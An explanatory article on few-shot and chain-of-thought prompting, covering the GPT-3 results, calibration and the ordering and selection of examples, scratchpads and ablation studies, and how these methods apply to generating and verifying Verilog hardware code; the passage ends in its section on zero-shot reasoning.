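# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, and their use in hardware design

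## Prompts, language models and hardware code

Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting are two ways of writing a prompt, the text that a language model continues or answers. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples of a task before the real question. A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers first developed both techniques on general tasks such as translation and arithmetic, and have since applied them to software and to the code that engineers use to design chips.

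A small task shows the difference. The plainest prompt, known as zero-shot, contains an instruction and the question:

```
Convert the binary number to decimal.
1101 =
```

A few-shot prompt adds solved examples:

```
Convert the binary number to decimal.
0110 = 6
1001 = 9
1101 =
```

In a chain-of-thought prompt the examples also include the working:

```
Convert the binary number to decimal.
0110 = 0×8 + 1×4 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 6
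1001 = 1×8 + 0×4 + 0×2 + 1×1 = 9
1101 =
```

A model that follows this pattern writes 1×8 + 1×4 + 0×2 + 1×1 before giving the answer, 13. This prompt combines few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, but an instruction to work step by step, without any examples, can also get a model to write out the steps.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave "zero-shot" and "few-shot" their present meaning for language models. A "shot" is one solved example, which many papers call a demonstration or exemplar. Both zero-shot and few-shot prompting leave the model's weights unchanged.

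### How a prompt changes the output

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give much the same answer. Higher temperatures produce more variety.

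The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of examples. A prompt changes the text and, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its output), but not the weights. For example, a decimal number is one plausible continuation of "1101 =" among several, but it becomes by far the most likely if two earlier lines each show a binary number equal to a decimal one. This ability to pick up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. Because it doesn't change the model, a later prompt without the examples gets no benefit from them.

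Chains of thought work through the same loop. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so when it has to produce "13", the text already contains the eight, the four and the one.

How much a prompt has to spell out depends on the model's training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text, so it may answer a bare question or continue with more questions, as an exam sheet would. Solved examples in the prompt make an answer more likely. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and a plain request is usually enough for it. A reasoning model is trained further still, usually by reinforcement learning, and writes a long chain of thought without being asked. The hardware literature uses these labels inconsistently. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*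 (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 102 papers, uses "base" for any general-purpose model that hasn't been adapted to hardware code, including models that are instruction-tuned in the sense used here.

### How engineers write hardware

A digital circuit consists of logic gates, which compute outputs from inputs, and flip-flops, which store one bit each. A clock signal switches steadily between 0 and 1 and determines when the flip-flops take in new values. Engineers usually describe the circuit at register-transfer level (RTL), stating what it computes and stores on each clock cycle, and use software to generate the gates. Most research on language models for hardware uses the language Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. The central task in this research is specification-to-RTL, in which the model is given a description in ordinary language and has to write the module, Verilog's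 unit of design.

The module below is a four-bit counter. It adds one on each clock cycle, wraps from 15 to 0, and goes back to 0 if the reset signal `rst` is 1 when the clock rises.

```
module counter(input clk, input rst, output reg [3:0] q);
  wire [3:0] next;
  assign next = q + 4'd1;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    if (rst) q <= 4'd0;
    else     q <= next;
  end
endmodule
```

The `assign` line describes combinational logic, which has no memory. Its output, `next`, is always one more than the current value of `q`. The `always @(posedge clk)` block describes clocked logic. The four flip-flops that store `q` load a new value at each rising edge of the clock and hold it until the following edge.

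The declarations reflect this difference. A `wire` stores nothing and carries whatever value drives it, while a `reg` keeps the last value that the code assigned to it. Verilog tools reject an `always` block that assigns to a wire or an `assign` statement that drives a reg. Despite its name, a `reg` yields a physical register only in a clocked block. In a block that begins with `always @(*)`, which runs again whenever one of its inputs changes, it can describe plain combinational logic. SystemVerilog's `logic` type removes much of this confusion.

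Hardware code differs from software most in how it treats time. A Python program runs its statements one after another, but the counter's adder and flip-flops are separate circuits that operate all the time. Moving the `assign` line below the `always` block would therefore leave the circuit unchanged. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (Lööw, 2025) describes every `assign` and every `always` block as a separate process that waits for a signal to change and then reacts. When several processes are ready, a simulator may run them in any order.

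Clocked blocks run in parallel, which is why they use the arrow `<=` for assignment. Suppose one block contains `a <= inp` and another contains `b <= a`. In the real circuit both flip-flops switch on the same clock edge, so `b` has to receive the old value of `a`. The arrow delays each update until all the blocks have read the old values. An ordinary `=` takes effect at once, so `b` would get the old or the new value depending on which block the simulator ran first. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, point out that such parallel behaviour is hard to trace for anyone who thinks in sequential steps, and language models learn mostly from sequential programs.

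Each example in a few-shot prompt for hardware code pairs a description with a finished module. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) uses a circuit that adds one to an eight-bit input as its first example. The next example puts a clocked register in front of the adder, and the last is a small state machine, a circuit that moves between a few named states according to its input.

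### How to tell whether generated hardware works

Compilation is the easiest check to run. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's grammar, such as a block without its `end`, or one of its fixed rules, such as an assignment to a wire inside an `always` block. It doesn't check whether the circuit does what it is meant to do, so it accepts a counter that counts down even if the design calls for counting up.

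Most researchers check whether a design works by simulating it with a testbench, code that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a decimal counter that should go from 9 back to 0, but whose code resets it only at 10 or above. The code compiles, and the counter's first ten values are right. Simulation exposes the error only if the testbench runs long enough for the counter to reach 10. A testbench can also miss a fault because its inputs never reach the faulty part, or because it never checks the output where the fault would appear. Testing every input combination is rarely possible. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 combinations, and a simulator testing a billion per second would need almost 600 years.

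Testbenches also sometimes fail correct designs. Besides 0 and 1, Verilog signals can have the value `x`, meaning unknown, and the counter above would output `x` in simulation until its first reset. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) documents cases where the reference design set its output to 0 before the first clock edge, although the specification mentioned no reset. A valid candidate that didn't set this starting value then failed because of a single early mismatch.

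Formal equivalence checking tries to prove that a generated circuit matches a trusted reference, rather than testing it on a sample of inputs. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025) describes how to do this with Yosys, an open-source hardware tool. Yosys joins the two circuits into one larger circuit, feeds both the same inputs and compares all their outputs. A solver then searches for an input that makes the outputs differ. If it finds one, the engineer gets it as a counterexample. If none exists, two combinational circuits are equivalent. Clocked circuits are harder to check because their outputs also depend on what they have stored. For these, the tool shows that the circuits agree from reset and that agreement on one cycle carries over to the next. Ghorab and colleagues limit this reasoning to 30 cycles to save computation, so the check can miss a difference that appears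 only after a longer run.

The proof also depends on the quality of a reference design that someone must already have written. It can be too strict when the specification is loose. For example, "Write a four-bit counter with a reset" leaves open whether the reset waits for the clock, so a model that chose differently from the reference would fail even though its design fits the request. In *VeriLadder*, Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) therefore ask that a specification determine its circuit, meaning that every design that satisfies it should behave identically.

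Synthesis translates RTL into gates and flip-flops, and some code that works in simulation does not synthesize properly. Verilog includes constructs meant only for testing, such as a delay of a stated number of time units, and no synthesis tool can turn these into dependable hardware. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) describes traffic-light controllers that passed simulation but failed synthesis because their code lacked a default branch for unused states. The testbench never put them into such a state. Successful synthesis is weak evidence of quality, because a design that computes the wrong function can still synthesize cleanly. Rajabi and colleagues also list defects that draw only a warning from Yosys, including accidental latches and two gates driving the same wire with conflicting values. A latch is a storage element that appears when combinational code does not specify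 an output for some case, so the circuit has to hold the old value.

A design that compiles, passes simulation and can be synthesized may still be too slow, too large or too power-hungry to use. *TuRTLe* (Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) measures these properties after those checks and compares the results with a human engineer's version of the same circuit. Many benchmarks stop at simulation, so "correct" in a paper on hardware code often means only that the design passed its testbench.

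### Counting correct answers

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore collect several answers to each problem and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The usual formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*:

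pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of answers sampled for a problem, c is the number of correct ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. The fraction is the share of k-answer selections that contain no correct answer.

If 5 of 20 samples for a problem are correct, the formula gives 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 15,504 ways to choose five samples from the twenty, and 3,003 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 0.81. Chen and colleagues show that raising the failure rate to the fifth power instead, which gives 1 − 0.75^5, or about 0.76, produces a biased estimate. That calculation treats the selection as if the same sample could be chosen twice.

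A pass@5 of 0.81 helps an engineer only if something, such as a good testbench, can pick out a right answer from the five. Pinckney and colleagues report only pass@1 because people who use a coding assistant normally ask it once. The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 also shows whether more sampling helps. If a model gets 5 of 20 answers right on each of four problems, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@5 is 0.81. If it always solves one of the four and never solves the others, both scores are 0.25.

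### Why public Verilog is scarce

Software developers publish enormous amounts of code, but chip companies mostly keep their RTL private because it is among their most valuable intellectual property. In May 2020, Chen and colleagues collected 179 GB of distinct Python files from public repositories on GitHub and kept 159 GB after filtering. *VerilogDB* (2025) gathered about 2 GB of Verilog, some 72,600 modules, from GitHub, a public archive of circuit designs and textbooks. The Python dataset is roughly eighty times larger, but the two were filtered differently, so the ratio is only an indication.

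The number of modules collected varies a good deal with the rules for inclusion. For *OpenRTLSet*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) accepted only code licensed for commercial use. They found about 102,000 Verilog modules and added 29,000 by translating designs from other languages. PyraNet, which has a more restrictive licence, contains around 692,000 samples. Some researchers have used language models to write the training data. GPT-3.5 produced both the descriptions and the code in RTLCoder, a set of about 27,000 pairs. Generating data this way makes more of it available, but the model that wrote it was itself trained on little Verilog.

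Scarce training data makes fine-tuning difficult, and so does confidentiality. Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriInteresting* that many companies are reluctant to let outside models or cloud services handle their designs. Prompting needs no training set. An engineer can use a model that was not trained on the company's code, and either write three examples that reveal nothing confidential or ask the model to reason before it answers.

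## 2020-2021: Few-shot prompting with GPT-3

Before 2020, researchers who wanted a language model to classify reviews or answer questions usually fine-tuned it for that one task. Fine-tuning gave the best scores on most benchmarks, but every new task needed its own labelled dataset. Brown and colleagues also objected that a model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up patterns that hold only in that dataset, and that people manage most language tasks after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

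GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had suggested an alternative, because it could attempt some tasks from a prompt alone. It had 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 40 GB of training text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). It even translated a little French, although OpenAI had filtered its training text to English and only about 10 MB of French remained. But its scores were poor. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model was too small.

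### The GPT-3 experiments

To test this, they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. "GPT-3" without a qualifier usually means the largest. They gave each model the same tasks under three conditions: zero-shot, one-shot (a single example) and few-shot (as many examples as would fit). The models could take in 2,048 tokens, which left room for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks. They drew the examples at random from each task's training set. More examples usually helped, but not always, so when a task had separate development data, they tried several numbers of examples on that data and used the best number for the final test.

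The table gives the largest model's results on six tasks. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. For the two sets of factual questions, the last column gives the score of the best system that also had to answer without looking anything up.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
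|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| French to English translation | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| RACE (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

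On the LAMBADA benchmark, examples showed GPT-3 what form the answer should take. The right answer is always the single word that ends the sentence, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and included several solved ones in the prompt, which made the rule clear. With only one solved example, GPT-3 scored lower than with none. The ten-point gain from zero-shot to few-shot is not due only to the examples, because the zero-shot test kept the original format.

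When GPT-3 translated French to English, most of the gain from examples came from the first one. Its BLEU score rose by 12.5 points with one example and by another 5.5 with 64. GPT-3 was weaker at translating out of English, probably because 93% of its training text was English. Its English-to-French score reached only 32.6, against 45.6 for the best supervised system.

The team also invented tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, the model had to recover "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It almost never managed this from an instruction alone, but with 100 examples it succeeded about two-thirds of the time. In arithmetic, few-shot GPT-3 correctly answered all two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit additions. It had to give each answer without writing out any steps. Memorisation explains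 little of this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. When the model got an answer wrong, it had often failed to carry a one.

Examples helped large models more than small ones. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, even with examples. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy, although Brown and colleagues warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

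Few-shot prompting still fell well short of the best fine-tuned systems on many tasks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, a much smaller model from 2018, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On the SuperGLUE test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, which is chance level, and several rewordings of the prompt made no difference. GPT-3 was also weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Brown and colleagues suspected that it had general difficulty comparing two pieces of text. Adding examples barely improved its results on RACE, as the table shows.

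Some of GPT-3's scores may be slightly too high because a bug left some test questions in the training data that the team had meant to remove. Retraining the model would have cost too much. The team's own analysis found little effect on most benchmarks.

### Biases towards certain answers

Brown and colleagues drew their examples at random and mostly reported one score per task, which hid how much the score depended on which examples they drew. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews to be labeled Positive or Negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every possible order of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. With one pair of examples, reversing the order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The spread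 in accuracy often remained large with 16 examples or a bigger model.

"Calibrate Before Use" (2021) traced the instability of few-shot prompting to three biases in GPT-3. First, the model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt. This explains why one example can give lower accuracy than none, since the model tends to repeat that example's label. Second, it favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this bias could outweigh the first. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, it answered Negative nearly 90% of the time. Third, it favoured words that are common in ordinary text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

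Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. Their illustration is a prompt with two solved examples, "Subpar acting" labelled Negative and then "Beautiful film" labelled Positive. Where the review to be judged would normally stand, they put "N/A". This says nothing about any film, so an unbiased model would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. To correct the answer for a real review, one divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and picks the larger result. Suppose the model rates a lukewarm review 58% Positive and 42% Negative:

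```
Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94
Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10
```

The corrected answer is Negative. With two labels, the procedure amounts to raising the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It needs no extra labelled data, but users have to repeat the "N/A" measurement whenever the examples, their order or the wording changes. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such empty inputs in their experiments.

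With four examples, calibration raised the small model's average on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the largest GPT-3's average on a news-topic task from 61.0% to 85.9%. It helped less on SST-2, where the largest model was already reliable, raising its score from 93.6% to 94.3%. Calibration also helped a later open model, BLOOM. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports a four-shot average of 71.7% without correction, 75.9% with Zhao and colleagues' method and 78.5% with a newer one. Calibration suits tasks with a short list of possible answers. For longer outputs, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because in their tasks it almost entirely determined the rest, which would not be true of a page of code.

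### The order of the examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) prompted four sizes of GPT-2 and several of GPT-3 with the same four SST-2 examples, two of each label, in all 24 orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. Calibrating the outputs raised accuracy a good deal, but it still varied widely between orders.

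No order worked well in general. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. The rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models, so knowing which orders worked well for one was practically no help in choosing an order for the other. Larger models gave steadier results on only some tasks. The largest GPT-3 was steady on SST-2, but when it had to separate subjective from objective sentences, its results still typically differed from their average by about seven points (one standard deviation).

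An engineer with plenty of labelled data could test each order and keep the best, but anyone with that much data has less need of few-shot prompting. Lu and colleagues therefore had the model write its own test inputs. They prompted it with the examples in every order, collected the new inputs it produced and threw away the labels, which might be wrong. Then they ran each order on these inputs and scored it by the entropy of the predicted labels:

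entropy = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of inputs that receive label v. With two labels and natural logarithms, an even split scores 0.69 and a 90/10 split scores 0.33. Preferring orders with high entropy excludes those that push all predictions towards one label. On SST-2, this raised the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. Using the true test answers to pick orders would have given 86.1%. Across eleven tasks and all model sizes, the relative gain averaged 13%. Because the method favours even predictions, it could reject the best order on data where nearly every input really does have the same label.

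### Choosing similar examples

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied which examples to put in the prompt. Their method selects examples for each new question from a pool of questions with known answers. A separate, smaller model turns the new question and each question in the pool into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The pool questions closest to the new one then go into the prompt with their answers.

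In a first trial on 100 questions from Natural Questions, the ten nearest examples gave 46.0% correct answers, compared with 31.0% for the ten farthest. On the full test set, 64 random examples gave 28.6%, while 64 examples retrieved with the best vector model gave 41.6%. When the task was to write a sentence describing a table, two retrieved examples raised the BLEU score from 28.4 to 40.3. Accuracy on film reviews had less room to improve and rose from 88.0% to 92.0%. On TriviaQA, the examples chosen by one vector model did slightly worse than random ones.

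Part of the gain on factual questions came from facts in the examples. One test question was which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, are modelled on. The retrieved examples included almost the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 answered correctly with these examples but named a different garden with random ones. But copying alone doesn't account for the result, because returning the answer to the nearest question in the pool got 24.0% right, far below GPT-3 with the same kind of retrieval.

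The method also needs a large pool of labelled examples. The pool for Natural Questions held 79,000, and accuracy rose as the pool grew. Although each prompt contains only a few examples, the system needs as much labelled data as fine-tuning would, which makes it hard to use for Verilog, where little public data exists.

Order hardly mattered in this study, where five arrangements of the retrieved examples scored between 41.6% and 42.8%. Zhao and Lu found that order mattered more, but on different tasks. A prompt with 64 questions and mostly different answers doesn't bias the model towards any single label, so the biases that affected the film-review prompts had less effect here.

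### Do the examples teach the task?

Brown and colleagues called language models "few-shot learners" in their title, but their paper leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises tasks from its training. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued for recognition in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They reasoned that nobody could learn French from ten sentence pairs, so the knowledge must already be in the weights, and the examples only indicate which of the model's abilities to use. If so, a well-written instruction should work just as well as examples.

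They tested the idea on French-to-English translation with two models they believed were the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. Their simplest prompt was "French: [sentence]" followed by "English:". On the larger model, it scored 33.3 BLEU with no examples and 33.4 with ten. When they reran OpenAI's prompt format with ten examples, it scored 27.9.

This is good evidence that Brown and colleagues had underrated zero-shot prompting, but it doesn't show that examples are useless. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun. On the smaller model, OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 25.1, while the simple prompt with no examples scored 23.5. Reynolds and McDonell also tested only translation, which the training text covers well.

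Adding one example to the simple prompt lowered the larger model's score from 33.3 to 27.6. The outputs showed that the model sometimes mistook the example and the new sentence for consecutive parts of one story, so meaning from the first carried over into the second.

Later results only partly support Reynolds and McDonell. Well-known tasks do seem to need little more than a task label. Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, scores 94.7% on SST-2 without examples and 94.9% with random ones. But *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found large gains well beyond the handful of examples that should be enough to identify a task. For a version of Llama 2 that accepts long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 examples added an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. Recognition also doesn't easily explain the symbol-removal task, which GPT-3 could barely do without examples. Experiments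 with randomly assigned labels have since complicated the question.

### How much selection still matters

Accuracy now varies less with the choice and order of examples than it did in 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and the small commercial model GPT-5 nano on classification, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. For each task they used ten sets of examples, each in ten different orders. Accuracy varied by 2.3 points (again one standard deviation) when they changed the set and by 2.0 when they changed only the order. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2 had varied by about ten points between sets of four examples. The tasks differ, so the two studies' results are only roughly comparable.

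Testing can find a good order for the examples in a prompt, but that order may not work as well on other problems. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on labelled development questions and kept the best. On classification tasks, the chosen order came within about 1% of the best order in hindsight, and around 250 development questions were enough to find it. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another set. They did not test code generation or the largest commercial models.

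Careful selection of examples helps much less when the prompt has room for many of them. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compared selection methods on 18 datasets and found no significant advantage over random choice once examples filled a long prompt, where having enough examples mattered more than how they were chosen.

The choice of examples can still matter a lot in short prompts. In *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) report results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 44.1% with no examples, 46.4% with random ones and 66.3% with the most similar ones. On common-sense questions, random examples slightly lowered its score and similar ones raised it by about a point.

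*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect on five classification tasks, including MNLI. Llama 3 8B averaged 66.4% with no examples, 73.3% with random examples and 74.8% with examples that shared words with the question. The random sets may have done so well because they always contained one example of each label. The best result, 77.6%, came from a method that draws random sets and uses a small trained model to predict whether each will work for the question. Most of the improvement over zero-shot therefore came from having examples at all, and choosing them well added another 4.3 points. The model got some questions right with almost any set of examples and others with only a few particular sets, and it got some wrong with almost every set.

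## 2021-2022: Prompts that make a model write out its reasoning

Few-shot prompting worked better in larger models on many tasks, but size helped little with problems that take several steps. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, contains many of these. In one, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The answer, 25 miles, takes two subtractions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested several sizes of Google's LaMDA model on GSM8K with ordinary few-shot prompts. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised accuracy from 3.6% to 6.5%. In preliminary tests, adding more examples to the prompt didn't help much either.

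The examples in these prompts paired each question with only an answer, so the model had to answer straight after the question. The techniques of 2021 and 2022 let it write out its reasoning first.

### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, started from a limit in how language models compute. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of work before its first token of output, however hard the problem is. They therefore had the model write its intermediate results into a "scratchpad", a stretch of ordinary output that comes before the answer. In their format, the scratchpad for 38 + 46 looks like this:

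```
3 8 + 4 6 , C: 0
3 + 4 , 4 C: 1
, 8 4 C: 0
0 8 4
```

C is the carry. The second line records that 8 + 6 leaves a 4 and carries 1, and the third adds 3 + 4 + 1 to get the 8. The spaces keep each digit in its own token.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Models that had learned to answer directly failed completely on nine- and ten-digit numbers. For models that used scratchpads, accuracy on these longer sums rose steadily with model size. The team also took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained them further to answer without it. These did no better than models that had never seen the steps, so the benefit seems to depend on writing the steps while solving the problem, rather than on the extra information the steps provide during training.

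Scratchpads also helped without fine-tuning, though less reliably. With four solved examples in the prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly. In another test, the model had to give the result of a short Python program, using a scratchpad that listed each line as it ran and the value of every variable at that point. Accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only under a changed scoring rule. The model kept giving the final variable the wrong name, so it would have scored about zero under the original rule.

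On Python programs written by people, a fine-tuned scratchpad model at first solved 5.1% of tasks, while a model that predicted the result directly solved 10.3%. The scratchpad model outperformed the direct model only after training on many more traces, and its best result was 26.6%.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei and colleagues dropped both the fixed layout and the fine-tuning. Their prompts contained a few examples with the reasoning written out in plain sentences. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still distinguishes this method from scratchpads, because a scratchpad is organised so that later steps can reuse stored results. The difference is small, since a model can also reuse results from ordinary sentences it has written.

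One example concerns a server room that starts with nine computers and gains five more each day from Monday to Thursday. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 29. The chain-of-thought version includes the steps before the answer: four days of five computers make 20, which is added to the original nine. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand, did not tune them, and used them for four of their five collections of maths problems. The fifth collection was multiple choice and had four examples of its own.

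They tested LaMDA, PaLM (a larger Google model), instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, Codex (OpenAI's model for code) and the smaller UL2. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of these models solved. The GPT-3 model sizes are presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
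| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on about 7,500 problems and paired with a second model trained to pick out good solutions. PaLM beat it by only two points, but with eight examples in the prompt and no training on the task.

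The gain from written reasoning depended on the kind of problem. The largest PaLM already solved 94.1% of one-step problems, and written reasoning did not change that. On MultiArith, a set of problems that need several operations, it raised the model's accuracy from 42.2% to 94.7%. Results on common-sense questions were mixed. PaLM's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, which includes questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, but GPT-3's fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA.

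Wei and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 50 correct and 50 wrong GSM8K answers from the largest LaMDA model. At least 48 of the correct answers followed from sound steps. For 23 of the wrong answers, the reasoning was nearly right, with a slip in arithmetic, a misplaced number or one missing step. For the rest, the model misunderstood the problem or wrote reasoning that made no sense. A correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because a model can easily reach it by luck.

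The order of the examples had greatly affected GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews, but it made little difference on maths problems. Who wrote the examples mattered somewhat more. With reasoning chains written by three different people, LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, all well above the 6.5% it scored without reasoning. Some tasks were much more sensitive to the prompt. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that got the model to do it perfectly.

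### Three simpler explanations

A chain of thought states the equation to solve, adds tokens (and so computation) before the answer, and may help the model draw on relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each of these effects with an ablation, which keeps one and removes the others. The scores below are for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on GSM8K and on MAWPS, an easier problem set.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS |
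|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

On GSM8K, having the model write only an equation before answering gave no benefit, because the hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the second. Asked for only an equation, the model mixed up the points with the minutes, wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second half and a total of 9. On MAWPS, where the equation is often easy to read off the question, the equation alone gave about half the gain that reasoning in sentences did.

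The dots were a test of whether extra computation was enough. The model wrote one dot for each character of the equation it would have needed, and scored the same as with no dots. Adding arbitrary tokens is therefore not enough, at least for a model that has not been trained to use them. The test was limited because an equation is much shorter than a full chain of thought, so the dots added less computation than a full chain would.

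One experiment tested whether worked examples help only by activating what the model already knows about arithmetic. It put the reasoning after the answer, so the prompt contained all the same reasoning, but the model had to give its answer before writing its own. The gain disappeared, so the model's answer must draw on the steps it has already written. The result doesn't show how the model uses those steps, which later experiments investigated.

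### Reasoning without examples

Wei and colleagues hadn't tested what a model does with no examples at all. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence could replace the worked solutions. Their method runs the model twice:

1. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
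2. The second prompt repeats all of this text, including the reasoning, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a small program takes the first number it finds.

The second run is needed because the model has no examples to imitate, so it may state its answer anywhere and in any form. For multiple-choice questions, the closing phrase is worded to get a letter instead.

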